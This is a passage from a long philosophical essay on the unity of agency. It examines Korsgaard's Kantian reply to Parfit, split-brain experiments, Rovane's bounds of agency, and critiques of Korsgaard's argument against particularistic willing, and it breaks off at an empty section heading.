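# The unity of agency: whether something driven by incompatible incentives can be a single agent

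## What it means for something to be one agent

In the philosophy of action, the problem of the unity of agency is to say when something with conflicting motives is a single agent and when it is only a place where those motives interact. Human beings are the standard example, since most people want more than they can have and some want incompatible things. Philosophers raise the same problem about states, companies and, more recently, artificial systems. Christine Korsgaard gave a Kantian answer in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) and developed it over the next two decades. She was replying to Derek Parfit, who thought that a person is nothing more than a body and a connected series of mental events.

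### Acts and events

In the loosest sense, anything that affects something else is an agent, including acid that corrodes metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. The *Agency* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard modern conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied acting to doing something intentionally and for a reason. An agent, in the sense that matters here, is something whose movements or outputs count as its own acts, and not merely as events that happen in it. A patient who kicks a ball has done something, but if his leg kicks because a doctor tapped his knee, that is only something that happened in him. An agent's acts can also include things it didn't intend, as when someone turns on a light just to see and alerts a burglar.

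A person's own motives can cause a movement without the movement being an act, as Davidson's example of a climber shows. The climber is holding another man on a rope, and he forms the intention to loosen his grip to escape the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand opens. He intended that movement and his intention caused it, but opening his hand was not something he did. Defenders of the causal theory of action answer that the intention must cause the movement in the right way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts explaining what the right way is as the most persistent problem they face. So when something has conflicting motives, the fact that one of them prevailed and caused a movement does not yet show that it acted.

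Some accounts of agency require much less than intentions. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose proposal the encyclopedia also describes, credit even bacteria with "minimal agency". They define an agent as a unified entity, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. Because unity is part of this definition, anyone who accepts it must show that something is unified in order to show that it is an agent. They also require that the entity maintain itself through its metabolism, so they deny that artificial systems have even minimal agency.

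### Incentives, maxims and reasons

An incentive, in the Kantian sense, is anything that prompts an agent toward an action, such as a desire, a fear or an impulse, rather than a payment or a training reward. Kant thought that reason supplies an incentive too. Herman (2007) describes a familiar picture, drawn from Kant's *Groundwork*, in which the will stands at a crossroads between desires and an interest of reason. She herself locates the conflict between morality and a source of desire. This definition doesn't settle how foreign an incentive is to the person who has it, which is still disputed. Pendlebury (2025) discusses critics who complain that Korsgaard's image of stepping back from a desire makes desires look like alien, brute impulses, though many of the same critics doubt that she meant it that way.

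An incentive only prompts an act. On the Kantian account, the act itself expresses a maxim, which is a policy of the form "do this act for the sake of this end in these circumstances". Korsgaard (2008) says in *Acting for a reason* that a person chooses the whole combination, an act done for the sake of an end, and she finds the same idea in Aristotle.

Two people can therefore do the same thing on different maxims. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) explains obligation with the example of a philosophy department that requires its students to take a logic course. A student might enrol because she sees why studying logic is a good idea, because she fears being refused her degree, or simply because the course is required. She would fill in the same form in each case, but if the department dropped the requirement, only a student who saw the point of studying logic would still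 have her original reason to take the course.

A reason, as the term is used here, is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action. Korsgaard, in *The Activity of Reason*, calls such considerations "substantive reasons" to distinguish them from the faculty of reason and its principles. A being is reason-responsive if it can recognise considerations for and against an action and act differently when they differ. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast, and leaves it at home when the forecast changes, is reason-responsive in this matter. In *Acting for a reason*, Korsgaard sets a higher standard for acting on a reason. The person must respond to the consideration and, in doing so, be aware that responding in just that way is appropriate. A dog that waits at the kerb while cars pass might be reason-responsive, but it is much less clear whether it meets Korsgaard's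 standard.

### A promise and a job

A woman has promised to help a friend through the month after an operation. A firm in another city then offers her a job she has wanted for years, starting that same month. She wants to take the job and to keep her word, but she cannot do both.

How serious her trouble is depends on how the two ends exclude each other. In the story as told, they conflict only because of their timing. She could achieve both if the firm agreed to wait or the hospital moved the operation.

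Other ends can never both be achieved. A man may want to spend his whole life in the village where he was born and also want to live abroad. He can't pursue one first and the other later, so he will have to give up at least one. Still, in pursuing either end he isn't trying to defeat the other. He would gladly have both if he could, and much of what he does for one, such as saving money, may serve the other as well.

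The conflict is harsher when achieving either end requires defeating the other. A gambler might want to be rid of his taste for gambling and also of the scruples that keep him from the tables. Any progress toward one end sets back the other, so he cannot even partly achieve both. Korsgaard repeats a report from Parfit and Thomas Nagel of a similar real case. A man had a split brain, meaning that the nerves joining its two hemispheres had been cut. One of his hands reached out to hug his wife, and the other shoved her away.

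People loosely describe all these situations as "conflicting desires". But an argument that works for the gambler may not apply to the woman with the job offer, who perhaps only needs to call the firm.

Suppose the firm will not wait, and she turns the job down and stays with her friend. She might have come to do this in more than one way.

In case one, she decides by the principle that a promise comes before her own advantage unless the friend releases her from it or keeping it would do serious harm. She considers both exceptions, finds that neither applies, and stays.

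In case two she also has a policy, but it is to follow her strongest desire. She considers what she wants, finds that she wants to stand by her friend more than she wants the job, and stands by her friend because that desire is stronger.

In case three she has no policy and does not take stock. Her two desires conflict, and the stronger one, the wish to stand by her friend, moves her to act.

Cases two and three are easy to confuse because in both the strongest desire is the one that leads to movement. Korsgaard distinguishes them when she remarks that a person may count the strength of a desire as a reason for acting on it, "but this is different from its simply winning". In case two the woman can fail by her own standard, either by misjudging which desire is strongest or by judging correctly and then doing something else. In case three she has no standard to fail. If the friend asked why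 she had stayed, she could answer in either case, "I wanted to, more than I wanted the job". In case two this would be a justification, whether or not a good one, while in case three it would only be a report of what happened.

Case three also differs from what Korsgaard calls particularistic willing, which is choosing an act for an end on a single occasion with no commitment about similar occasions. Someone who wills in that way is at least supposed to choose.

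### What "is it one agent?" can mean

Most readers will be somewhat inclined to say immediately that only the woman in case one really acts, or that the woman in case three is not an agent at all. These are different objections, but the phrase "one agent" makes them easy to confuse.

The question of whether something is one agent may be about number, such as whether a man with a split brain is one agent or two, or whether a company of four hundred people is four hundred agents or four hundred and one. It may instead be about ownership, meaning whether a particular act belongs to the whole, only to some part of it, or to nobody. Or it may be about coherence, meaning how well the agent holds together. Unlike the number of agents, on the face of it, coherence comes in degrees.

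The answers seem at first to vary independently. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs in perfect step are well coordinated, but they are still two agents, though philosophers disagree about whether doing something together also involves a further kind of agency beyond theirs. The climber is one agent, but the opening of his hand is not his act. Someone who starts learning Italian every January and gives up every March is one agent, and she does both things herself, but her actions are not very well coordinated over time.

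Much of the argument in this field is about whether the answers are independent. David Velleman pointed out in 1992 that a person can disown the motive that moves her, and concluded that the causal theory, which explains her action by such motives, fails to account for her own part in it. Alfred Mele replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that she does take part in such cases, but defectively. Velleman's conclusion makes a failure of coherence count against ownership. Mele treats the two as separate, and someone who follows him could say that the woman in case three acts, but acts poorly. Someone more persuaded by Velleman will first want to know what part she plays in an explanation that mentions only two desires and which of them won.

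### At one time and over time

We can ask whether something is one agent at a single moment or over a stretch of years. Korsgaard starts with the single moment. A person reading an article may also be sitting in a chair, tapping her foot and feeling thirsty, and she has loves, vices and plans that she isn't thinking about. We can ask what makes all of that one person even at that moment. Unity over time is a further question. The woman with the job offer has to deal with two desires today, and also with a promise she made some weeks ago. If little connects her to the person who made it, it is hard to see why the promise should matter more to her than a stranger's would. Something might be unified at a given moment but not over time. Korsgaard raises the possibility, in order to argue against it, that one body could house a series of agents, each unified only for its moment.

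Parfit's work made unity over time look shallower than most people suppose. He published an early essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, in 1973 and set out his full theory, which he called Reductionism, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of linked bodily and mental events. On this view, there is no soul or ego that exists separately from the body and the experiences, and no "further fact" about being the same person once the physical and psychological facts are settled. Parfit still accepted that persons exist. *The Unimportance of Identity* compares a person to a bronze statue, which is distinct from the bronze because melting destroys only the statue, but which has no separate existence from the bronze. He thought that nations are related to their citizens and territory in the same way,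 and he declined to follow Buddhist texts that deny the existence of persons altogether.

On the psychological version of the view, direct connections hold a life together. A memory connects a person to a past experience, an intention connects her to the later act that carries it out, and a belief or desire connects her days by lasting. Parfit calls the holding of such connections *connectedness*, and counts it as strong if, over any day, there are at least half as many connections as hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Strong connectedness cannot be identity, because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. An adult may be strongly connected to herself yesterday, and she in turn to herself the day before, and so on, yet have very few connections to herself twenty years ago. Parfit therefore defines *continuity*,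 which is transitive, as the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A person today is the same as a past person if the two are continuous, provided that the continuity has the right kind of cause and has not branched, as it would if a machine copied someone who went on living.

Some questions about identity then have no answer. Parfit's example is a club that stops meeting; years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule or legal fact settles whether it is the same club, there is nothing more to find out, and Parfit calls the question empty. In his later essay, he argues that the question "would that person be me?" is also empty for some imagined operations that replace part of a person's body with exact duplicates of its cells. Philosophers still dispute the theory. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* (2024) defends it against Mark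 Johnston's objections by adopting a more radical form that Buddhist philosophers developed.

If Parfit is right, the events of a life have no separate owner, and it is no longer obvious whom we mean when we ask whether an act was hers. In reply, Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep metaphysical fact ties a person to her future, and looks for the tie in the need to act.

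## Why acting requires one agent, and what sets its boundary

David Hume described a person as a bundle of perceptions. Korsgaard accepts this description as far as it goes, but she thinks we have to treat the bundle as one thing because it has to act. She finds a similar thought in Aristotle's *On the Soul*. People have appetites that oppose their reason, but whatever starts them moving must be a single thing, since they end up doing one thing and not another.

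### Sharing a body and making a choice

Korsgaard begins her argument with the body. If the two halves of someone's brain disagree about what to do and each sends its own orders to the limbs, the two sides of the body will try to do different things, and neither half will achieve anything. Korsgaard compares the halves to the parties in John Rawls's original position, an imaginary meeting whose members must agree unanimously on principles of justice. The halves must somehow reach a common decision because they have only one body with which to act. A person's conflicting motives also share one body, so she must eliminate the conflict between them if she is to do anything.

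So far, this could describe a mere contest of forces, as in case three of the woman with the job offer. Korsgaard therefore adds a claim about deliberation. She allows that the strongest desire may win whenever someone chooses, but a person who is deliberating cannot think of her choice that way. If the woman waited to see which desire would win, she would only be predicting her choice and would still not have decided. To decide, she has to regard herself as something over and above her desires that chooses which of them to act on, and she needs reasons to choose. Korsgaard infers that the woman must have some principle or way of choosing that she sees as expressing herself. Someone who identifies with such a principle is a law to herself, and this unifies her.

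The woman only has to see herself as this chooser when she deliberates, whatever psychologists discover about how she makes decisions. The chooser doesn't have to exist as a separate thing inside her. Korsgaard makes the same claim about free will. She calls free agency and unified personal identity "Postulates of Practical Reason", Kant's term for things we must assume for practical purposes but cannot prove theoretically.

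### Nations, states and agents of other sizes

Parfit had compared persons to nations, but Korsgaard thinks states are a better comparison. A nation, as she uses the word, is a group of people with a shared history and traditions. It becomes a state when it adopts a way of resolving conflicts, making decisions, dealing with other states and planning for the future. Its citizens only need to give some decisions, made by particular citizens or bodies, the authority to count as decisions of the whole. No further entity comes into existence behind them. For practical reasons, the identity of a state also has to be more definite than that of a nation. Little may depend on whether two valleys with similar dialects contain one nation or two, but a foreign government that signs a treaty with them needs to know whom the signatures bind.

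If the point of being one agent is to coordinate action, it is unclear why the agent should be an individual human being. Korsgaard imagines Parfit replying that we could always act in groups. She answers that we often do, and that "there are agents of different sizes in the world". A group that needs to act as a unit has to form itself into a sort of person, such as a corporation. She still considers the human body the basic kind of agent, because the need for unity is greatest there. People who share a territory badly need a state, but psychological functions that share a body need unity even more, because a citizen who despairs of his government can emigrate or dig his own garden, while a desire can be acted on only through that body.

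Korsgaard uses the body as a criterion in this argument only because, with present technology, people act through single human bodies. Thomas Nagel imagined a society of "series-persons", who after the age of thirty have themselves copied in new matter once a year so that they no longer age. Korsgaard counts a series-person as one person, since it could carry out plans and keep up relationships through all of its bodies. Bernard Williams imagined "person-types", which have many copies alive at once. In her view a person-type is not one person, because its copies would not necessarily lead a common life. She does not think imaginary technology weakens her argument, since anyone living in Nagel's society would still have to act.

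### Split brains

Korsgaard supports her view with evidence about people with split brains. Surgeons had cut their corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (Schechter 2018) recounts how hard the effects were to detect. Examiners in the 1940s found very little wrong with such patients. After Bill Jenkins had the operation in 1962, a psychologist asked him to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. Using both hands, as was normal for the test, he scored zero. Two observers, Joseph Bogen and Michael Gazzaniga, then persuaded the psychologist to let him use only his left hand, and he succeeded.

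The right hemisphere mainly controls the left hand, and it tends to be better at arranging patterns. Later experiments relied on the same crossed connections. What a person sees to the left of where she is looking goes to her right hemisphere, and what she sees to the right goes to her left hemisphere, which in most people controls speech. Normally the hemispheres share this information through the corpus callosum. In an experiment that Roger Sperry described in 1968, a patient looked at the middle of a screen while a dollar sign appeared on the left and a question mark on the right. He said he had seen a question mark, and nothing on the left. He then closed his eyes and used his left hand to draw what he had seen, and he drew the dollar sign. Until he looked at the paper, he said he had drawn the question mark.

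Korsgaard concludes from such cases that the hemispheres have no deeper metaphysical relation than two married people, who share a home and may communicate. She notes that the patients usually behave normally because their hemispheres have other ways of communicating. When the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right hemisphere feels the tug and looks too. She infers that even the unity of consciousness consists in coordinating activities such as looking and remembering, and does not require a single subject behind them. Two people who can communicate may also become a single agent for a given activity.

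Her view that the lack of integration came to light only in experiments was probably too strong. According to Schechter, patients often complain of continuing trouble with the left hand. It may unbutton a shirt the patient is trying to button, or take things from a supermarket shelf that the patient doesn't mean to buy. Still, patients generally report that they are doing well, and their friends and families agree.

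More recent studies have made the textbook description controversial. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. The patients couldn't compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right, so their vision was divided. But they could detect a stimulus anywhere in the visual field and recognise it well above chance, and it made no difference whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. This was true even when they were highly confident, and Pinto and colleagues took high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

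Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres might have been informing each other through cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from movements that the other controls. A slight eye movement could reveal where a stimulus was without revealing what it was. They thought the data fitted this explanation, since a patient could report the location of a stimulus aloud or with the "wrong" hand but could not identify it. The two groups disagree even about what the patients could do, because Pinto and colleagues claimed that patients also recognized what the stimulus was more often than chance.

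Researchers from different sides of the dispute then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that perception is largely split in these patients, while the control of action seems to remain unified under certain conditions. They do not think this settles whether there are one or two conscious agents. Two agents might be synchronising their behaviour, or one agent might be receiving information that doesn't fit together, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture. They propose an experiment in which a patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two sets of choices were uncorrelated, it would be hard to maintain that one mind was making them.

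*Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of a single patient, found that he was very poor at matching stimuli across the two halves of his visual field, although he felt confident about his answers. He could combine information from both halves when the task forced him to work in deliberate steps. This is roughly what we would expect if Korsgaard is right that unity is partly something a person does, but working slowly also leaves more time for cross-cueing.

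Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four new patients and found the older pattern in the three whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. One of these three was right in all 26 trials on the same hand but in only 4 of 30 across hands. The fourth patient still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum at the back and made no mistakes in either condition. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, which analyses brain scans from a new group of such patients, also concludes that a small remnant can be enough.

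Bekir and colleagues think that cross-cueing may explain the earlier signs of unity. Their own evidence is limited, because some tests had only a few trials. One patient with a complete cut named three of five objects held in his left hand, and they classified this as chance, although it narrowly missed their threshold for significance. He also arranged blocks equally well with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks. Pinto and colleagues had claimed only that the textbook pattern isn't universal, and three patients who show that pattern cannot refute this.

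The experiments don't settle how many minds a split-brain patient has. Schechter presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: a split-brain patient has two minds, the patient is one person, and every person has exactly one mind. Philosophers have usually rejected one of the first two, but she rejects the third. She thinks at least some of these patients contain two thinkers, each an intentional agent with its own perspective and intentions. The two influence each other mostly indirectly, as when the speaking hemisphere learns about the dollar sign by seeing it on the paper. But neither recognises the other as a second thinker or can distinguish itself from the other, so she considers them parts of one person. She adds that patients differ, and that her description probably doesn't fit one well-known patient, N.G.

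In *Split brains*, Schechter (2017) observes that most arguments against counting two minds in a split-brain patient rest on the fact that the patient seems to be one person. Korsgaard also counts one person, but her reason is that the hemispheres coordinate their actions. If Schechter is right that two agents remain even when they coordinate well, sharing a body and coordinating well within it isn't enough to make them one agent.

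### Rovane on where an agent begins and ends

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that an agent of the kind we call a person exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. On her view, the body plays no part in setting the agent's boundary. Having this commitment means aiming to remove contradictions among one's beliefs, rank one's preferences consistently and reach a single judgment, all things considered, about what to do. An agent may often fail at this and still have the commitment, because without the commitment, inconsistency would not be a failure. If a woman believes both that a bridge is safe and that it is not, she ought to correct the contradiction. If she thinks it safe and her brother thinks it unsafe, one of them is mistaken, but neither has to be irrational.

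Rovane thinks that human beings have this commitment only if they have some reason for it, such as a project they couldn't carry out otherwise, and not simply because they are alive. Such a project can span several human lives or take up only part of one. Suppose two scientists run a laboratory together. They pool all their evidence and aims concerning it, and they decide what to do next without either asking what she would prefer on her own. On Rovane's view, they could form one agent with two bodies. A man who works as a customs inspector by day and keeps a smuggler's accounts by night might house two agents, if he never tried to fit the two sets of aims into one ranking, deliberated separately within each set, and pursued long projects in each.

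If the agent does not exist until someone has made the commitment, who makes it? Rovane's defender can reply that several thinkers, or several strands of one person's thinking, could become one agent by beginning to deliberate together, just as the founders of a company sign its articles before the company exists.

Korsgaard believes that functions sharing a human body have no real alternative to unity, whereas on Rovane's view the inspector and the accountant may need only a timetable. Korsgaard could reply that a timetable is already a small constitution. But two states that agree to use a river on alternate days don't become one state, because each still decides everything else for itself. Whether the parties form one agent seems to depend on how much they must decide together. The inspector and the accountant share one body, one bank account and perhaps sixteen waking hours a day, so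 they must decide a great deal together, though possibly not everything.

### Does the need to act make one agent?

The need to settle conflicts does not show that there is one agent. Two drivers who meet on a narrow bridge have to settle which of them will reverse, or neither will get across, but settling it does not make them one agent. Even in a single body, conflicting motives need to be settled only when they would otherwise interfere with each other's use of the body. Someone may defer to his mother every Sunday and defy her the rest of the week without ever having to reconcile the two. When motives do collide, the stronger may prevail without anyone choosing between them. The argument from the body therefore shows at most that one thing will happen. To show that someone chose it, Korsgaard has to rely on her claim about deliberation.

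Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, objects that having to think of ourselves as unified doesn't show that we are. He quotes Henry Sidgwick, who denied that being unable to act rationally without assuming something is sufficient reason to believe it. Anomaly also argues that deliberation depends on facts it can't supply. Someone deciding between two trains to Brooklyn has to rely on beliefs about where the trains go. A deliberator may also have to take facts about what a person is as given.

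Anomaly thinks that Korsgaard's appeal to two standpoints makes matters worse. She says we can legitimately view ourselves either practically, as agents who choose, or theoretically, as natural objects whose behaviour has causes. If the practical view implies that Picasso at seventy-five is the same person as he was at twenty-five, and the theoretical view implies that he is not, she must either accept a contradiction or say that truth is relative to a standpoint. The same difficulty could arise over whether someone is one agent now. Anomaly also considers a more modest interpretation, on which it is merely useful to believe in one's unity. In an example he borrows from Robert Nozick, a mother has practical reasons, perhaps good ones, not to believe the evidence that her son committed a terrible crime, but they have no bearing on whether he did it.

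*Agency and Responsibility* makes a related complaint about Korsgaard's claim that people who deliberate must regard themselves as the first causes of what they will. Causation is a theoretical notion, and she doesn't explain what a first cause would be from a purely practical point of view.

Simon Blackburn disagrees with Korsgaard only in part. In a 1997 essay on Parfit, he agreed with her that practical reasoning involves a "purely formal unity of the self". A year later, in a passage of *Ruling Passions* that Anomaly quotes, he rejected the idea that people can rise above their emotions and circumstances to create an identity. He wrote that a person who deliberates is already a tangle of desires, inherited attitudes and half-formed ambitions: "You do not manage, ever, to stand apart from all that." If he is right, whatever seems to choose among a person's desires consists of more attitudes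 of the same kind.

Korsgaard can accept much of this, since she never claimed that the chooser exists apart from the person's psychology. The woman with the job offer may respect promises only because her parents taught her to, but that respect can still serve as her principle of choice if it determines which of her other motives she counts as reasons. Korsgaard answers that calling unity an illusion assumes the theoretical standpoint has priority, which is the point in dispute, but this answer alone only produces a stalemate.

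Her comparison with the state suggests a better reply. If enough citizens treat a parliament's vote as their common decision and act accordingly, they make it their common decision. In the same way, a person who identifies with a principle of choice may be producing her unity rather than describing a unity that already existed. This also removes the apparent contradiction with Parfit, at least about unity at a single time, because he never denied that bodies and mental events could be organised like this.

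But if citizens proclaim a constitution that no official obeys, they have not yet made a state. Likewise, someone may regard herself as one agent while the principle she identifies with has no influence on what she does. Sperry's patient spoke sincerely, as one person, about what he had drawn, but he was wrong about what his own hand had done. Regarding oneself as one agent can help to make it true only if it affects how one acts, and other people can investigate whether it does. Korsgaard therefore cannot keep the practical standpoint as separate from the theoretical one as she wants to. A psychologist might discover that a woman who believes she is keeping a promise on principle is really like the woman in case three, whose stronger desire simply moved her.

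## The argument that a will needs more than particular incentives

Korsgaard thinks that a person who deliberates must have a principle of choice, meaning a general way of deciding which incentives to act on. It isn't obvious why the principle has to be general, since the woman with the job offer could perhaps decide to stay with her friend just this once and treat the decision as unrelated to any other. Korsgaard argues that she could not, because someone who chose that way would have no self to do the choosing. Each version of the argument is only a few pages long, but much of her theory depends on it.

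### Cohen's objection about self-made law

Korsgaard gave *The Sources of Normativity* as lectures in 1992. The 1996 book includes comments by G. A. Cohen, Raymond Geuss, Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams, and her reply. Michael Bratman called it "a major work of the first importance" in his 1998 review.

In the lectures she had traced obligation to laws that people make for themselves. Cohen replied, drawing on Hobbes, that a sovereign's own laws don't really bind him, because he can repeal any that trouble him. In the same way, a woman who has made it her law to put promises first could repeal it on the morning the job offer arrives.

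Korsgaard doesn't deny that people may change their minds, but the issue is whether they need a reason to. Someone who could adopt a maxim for one occasion and then drop it for no reason would be willing particularistically. In her reply to the commentators, Korsgaard makes her first attempt to show that nobody can do this. If the attempt succeeds, a self-made law binds its maker at least a little. The maker may amend it, but only for a reason, and that reason will apply to other cases of the same kind.

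Cohen could fairly say that this is a weak constraint. The sovereign now has to give a reason for each repeal, but he is still the only judge of what counts as a reason.

The argument first appeared on pages 225 to 233 of the book. Korsgaard tried to clarify it in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), published in Spanish as *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022). She repeated it almost word for word in *Self-Constitution* (2009), under the heading "Against particularistic willing".

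### The steps of the argument

In a long review of the 2009 book, *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), Michael Garnett reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A being that identifies only with its incentives, and with no principle of choice, is a heap of impulses and not an agent.
2. Someone who wills particularistically can identify only with her incentives.
3. Therefore, someone who wills particularistically is not an agent.

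To identify with something, in this sense, is to regard it as expressing oneself, so that what it brings about is one's own doing.

To defend the claim about heaps, Korsgaard imagines someone who wants to do A and wants to do B but can't do both. She applies a principle that favours A, and does A. She regards the choice as her own because she regards the principle as expressing her. If she didn't, the principle would be a third force inside her, on a level with the two desires, that happened to add its weight to A. She would be a "passive spectator" of the conflict between these forces and couldn't think of herself as the cause of what followed. The example rests on Korsgaard's view that a rational will is a cause that is aware of itself as a cause. Such a will has to identify itself with something that produces the act, and Korsgaard thinks this can only be the principle of choice.

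Korsgaard's argument about particularistic willing starts from Kant's view that every act, even one done from duty, needs some incentive to suggest it. A person with a principle can distinguish herself from the incentive she acts on, because she would still have had the principle if a different incentive had come along. But a person who wills particularistically has nothing that extends beyond the occasion, so whichever incentive moves her is her whole law at that moment. If a different incentive moves her an hour later, there is no single person who acted both times. Korsgaard concludes that there is only "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses", and that having a particularistic will is no different from having no will at all.

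She sets a very strict condition on willing particularistically. The willer cannot even think of her incentive as an instance of a type. If the woman thought "I'm staying because I want to", she would be treating her wanting something as a reason, and it would be a reason on other days too. The woman has to act on this very incentive without thinking of it under any description that could also fit another.

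### Maxims that leave room for exceptions

Korsgaard agrees that situations differ and that sensible people make exceptions. In her view, a maxim can be as specific as the situation requires, and a person may even need a new one on every occasion. The person only has to regard each maxim as holding for all cases of exactly that kind.

Someone who holds a merely general principle thinks it applies to a wide range of similar cases, but she expects exceptions and doesn't have to explain them. A universal principle holds for every case of a precisely specified kind. Korsgaard adds the "provisionally universal" principle, which holds for every case of a kind unless there is a good reason why it should not. Someone who holds a principle this way admits that she may not have thought of everything, and if she meets an exception, she has to revise the principle to cover the new case.

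Korsgaard compares such principles to everyday causal laws. Striking a match produces a flame, other things being equal. If a match fails to light, we look for a cause, such as a gust of wind or a splash of water, instead of just saying that matches light most of the time.

Korsgaard's practical example is a person who becomes a doctor because she wants to be one. If everybody wanted to be a doctor and nothing else, the economy would collapse and nobody could practise medicine, even though wanting to be a doctor seems like a perfectly good reason to become one. Korsgaard thinks this shows that the maxim left out a condition, that society needs some people to be doctors. Adding the condition removes the difficulty.

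Even with this refinement, the argument may have a gap. Korsgaard infers that willing must be universal from the claim that it cannot be particularistic, but Markus Schlosser's *Review of Self-Constitution* points out that she hasn't ruled out willing that is merely general. A man might nearly always keep his promises but occasionally break one, and feel no need to say what was different about that case. He doesn't hold a universal principle, even provisionally, but he is still more than a collection of unrelated impulses.

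Korsgaard could reply that each broken promise raises the original problem again. Either he broke it because of some consideration, which he could write into his maxim, or he broke it for nothing he would recognise as a reason, and then it is unclear what part he played in breaking it. This is a fair reply about the broken promises, but it doesn't show that he lacks a self to identify with, because a principle he follows nineteen times out of twenty still distinguishes him from whichever incentive he happens to have.

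### How little the argument excludes

In the first case, the woman with the job offer stayed with her friend because she acted on her principle about promises, with its two exceptions. Her maxim is provisionally universal, so if she met an exception she had not foreseen, such as a friend who had lied to obtain the promise, she would have to add it to the list.

In case two, her policy was to follow her strongest desire. Korsgaard's argument doesn't condemn her. Korsgaard says explicitly that a person whose maxim is to do whatever she is inclined to do has adopted a universal principle, since she treats being inclined to do something as a reason to do it. Smith (2005) defends the argument in a blog post, *Willing and Normativity*, and adds that egoism meets its requirement for similar reasons.

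In case three, the stronger desire moved the woman. She made no choice, so she didn't will anything, particularistically or otherwise. The argument does exclude the woman in a fourth case, who considers the promise and the job and decides to stay, but only on this occasion. She accepts no implication for any other promise, or even for another month exactly like this one. She believes she has made a choice, but Korsgaard concludes that she is no different from the woman in case three.

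It is hard to say whether anyone has ever willed like this. A reader of Smith's post suggested someone at a party who sees a cake, wants it and eats it without thinking about other cakes. The same reader mentioned correcting a misspelling, which is hardly an instinct but also involves no thought of future misspellings. Korsgaard's defenders can answer that a commitment doesn't have to be a conscious thought. If an editor corrects "recieve" on page three and finds it again on page nine, she has to correct it there too or have some reason for leaving it. The guest may turn down a second, identical piece of cake because she no longer feels like it, but then she seems to have a policy of eating what she feels like eating. If that is enough for a policy, almost everyone has one, and the argument excludes almost nobody.

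Korsgaard's argument requires an agent to have some general way of choosing among its incentives, but it doesn't require that the incentives, or the acts they lead to, fit together. The gambler discussed earlier wants to be rid of both his taste for gambling and his scruples about it. On Monday the wish to stop is stronger, and he gives his bank card to his brother. On Friday the wish to gamble is stronger, and he borrows money from a colleague. If his policy is to do whatever he most wants, he wills on both days, even though on Friday he undoes what he did on Monday. An observer might be unable to distinguish him from a man with the same desires and no policy.

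Korsgaard recognizes that this conclusion is thin. She uses "categorical imperative" for the requirement to act only on maxims that one can will as universal laws. The "moral law" is more demanding, and allows only maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable system of cooperation. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she describes how much can depend on the range of a person's law. Someone whose law is to act on the desire of the moment will behave like a wanton, Harry Frankfurt's term for a being that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Someone whose law covers her whole life will be some kind of egoist. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law. All of these people satisfy the categorical imperative in this thin sense, including an egoist who breaks his promises whenever that benefits him.

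The doctor example therefore seems to assume more than the argument establishes. It depends on what would happen if everybody acted on the maxim, but the argument against particularistic willing shows at most that a person's maxim must cover her own similar occasions. An egoist could accept that whatever justifies his action today will also justify a similar action tomorrow, and still see no reason to consider what would happen if everyone else acted the same way.

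### Desires about desires

Garnett thinks the argument fails to establish even this thin conclusion. In Korsgaard's example, a person must either identify with her principle of choice or regard it as one more force inside her. But she might instead identify with a higher-order desire, a desire about her own desires. Suppose she wants her loyalty to move her and doesn't want her ambition to. If this desire helps her loyalty prevail, she needn't feel like a spectator. She identifies with the higher-order desire, which means only that she experiences it as expressing herself.

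Korsgaard might insist that a higher-order desire is still an incentive, and so still a force acting on the person from outside. This fits her general picture, in which incentives start outside the self and principles belong to it. Garnett replies that the picture is only rhetoric at this stage, because she hasn't yet explained why nobody can identify with an incentive. Korsgaard also has some reason not to insist on the picture too strongly. Kyla Ebels-Duggan, one of the critics Pendlebury discusses, objects that if desires were alien impulses, they would be unfit to serve even as provisional reasons. A principle of choice would then have nothing suitable to choose among.

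Schlosser makes a broader objection to the same step. On a Humean account of agency, a person's acts are simply the effects of her desires and beliefs, provided that these belong to a suitably organised whole, so the Humean doesn't need to accept that the self is a mere bundle. When Korsgaard says that someone whose desires settled the matter would be a passive spectator, she begs the question by assuming that this account is false. Schlosser compares this to a dispute about free will. Roderick Chisholm believed that agents cause their acts in a way that can't be reduced to events inside them causing things. His opponents agree that agents cause their acts but think the reduction is possible. Neither side can win by adopting a definition that rules out the other's view. The reader who described the cake made much the same complaint about the heap of impulses, which he thought might just be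 a fickle or complicated person.

I think these objections defeat the spectator passage as a proof, but some of the worry behind it remains. The climber whose hand opened because his own intention unnerved him was something like a spectator, so a Humean still has to explain how the organisation of a person's desires distinguishes his case from an ordinary act. A higher-order desire may be part of the explanation. But the woman's wish to be moved by loyalty works just as a principle would, because it favours one kind of incentive over another whenever both are present. Korsgaard could therefore concede, without giving up much of her position, that a principle of choice may be a general higher-order desire.

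### Stepping back from a principle

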